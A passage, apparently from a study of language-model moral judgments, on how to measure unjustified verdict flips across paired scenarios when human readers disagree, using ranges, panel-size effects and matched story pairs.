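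The simplest way to handle disputed pairs is to report a range. Suppose a model flips on 40 of 200 pairs. Readers agree that the verdict should stay the same in 22 of the 40 and that it should change in 6, and they are split on the other 12. The share of pairs with an unjustified flip is between 11% and 17%, before any correction for noise. Dropping the disputed pairs would give a single number, but it would probably understate the model's inconsistency. Stories that divide readers are often borderline, and models flipped most on the Reddit dilemmas where their verdicts varied most.

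The range also depends on the number of readers. If 70% of people would say that the verdict should stay the same, at least four members of a five-person panel will give that answer only 53% of the time, so the same pair could count as clean with one panel and disputed with another.

Even when people disagree about whether the difference within a pair of scenarios matters morally, a study can detect inconsistency by comparing similar pairs. For example, whether a model should blame the nurse more after a death depends on one's view of moral luck. But if a death increases the model's blame in only one of two matching stories, about the nurse and a pharmacist, with no relevant difference between them, the model is inconsistent on either view.
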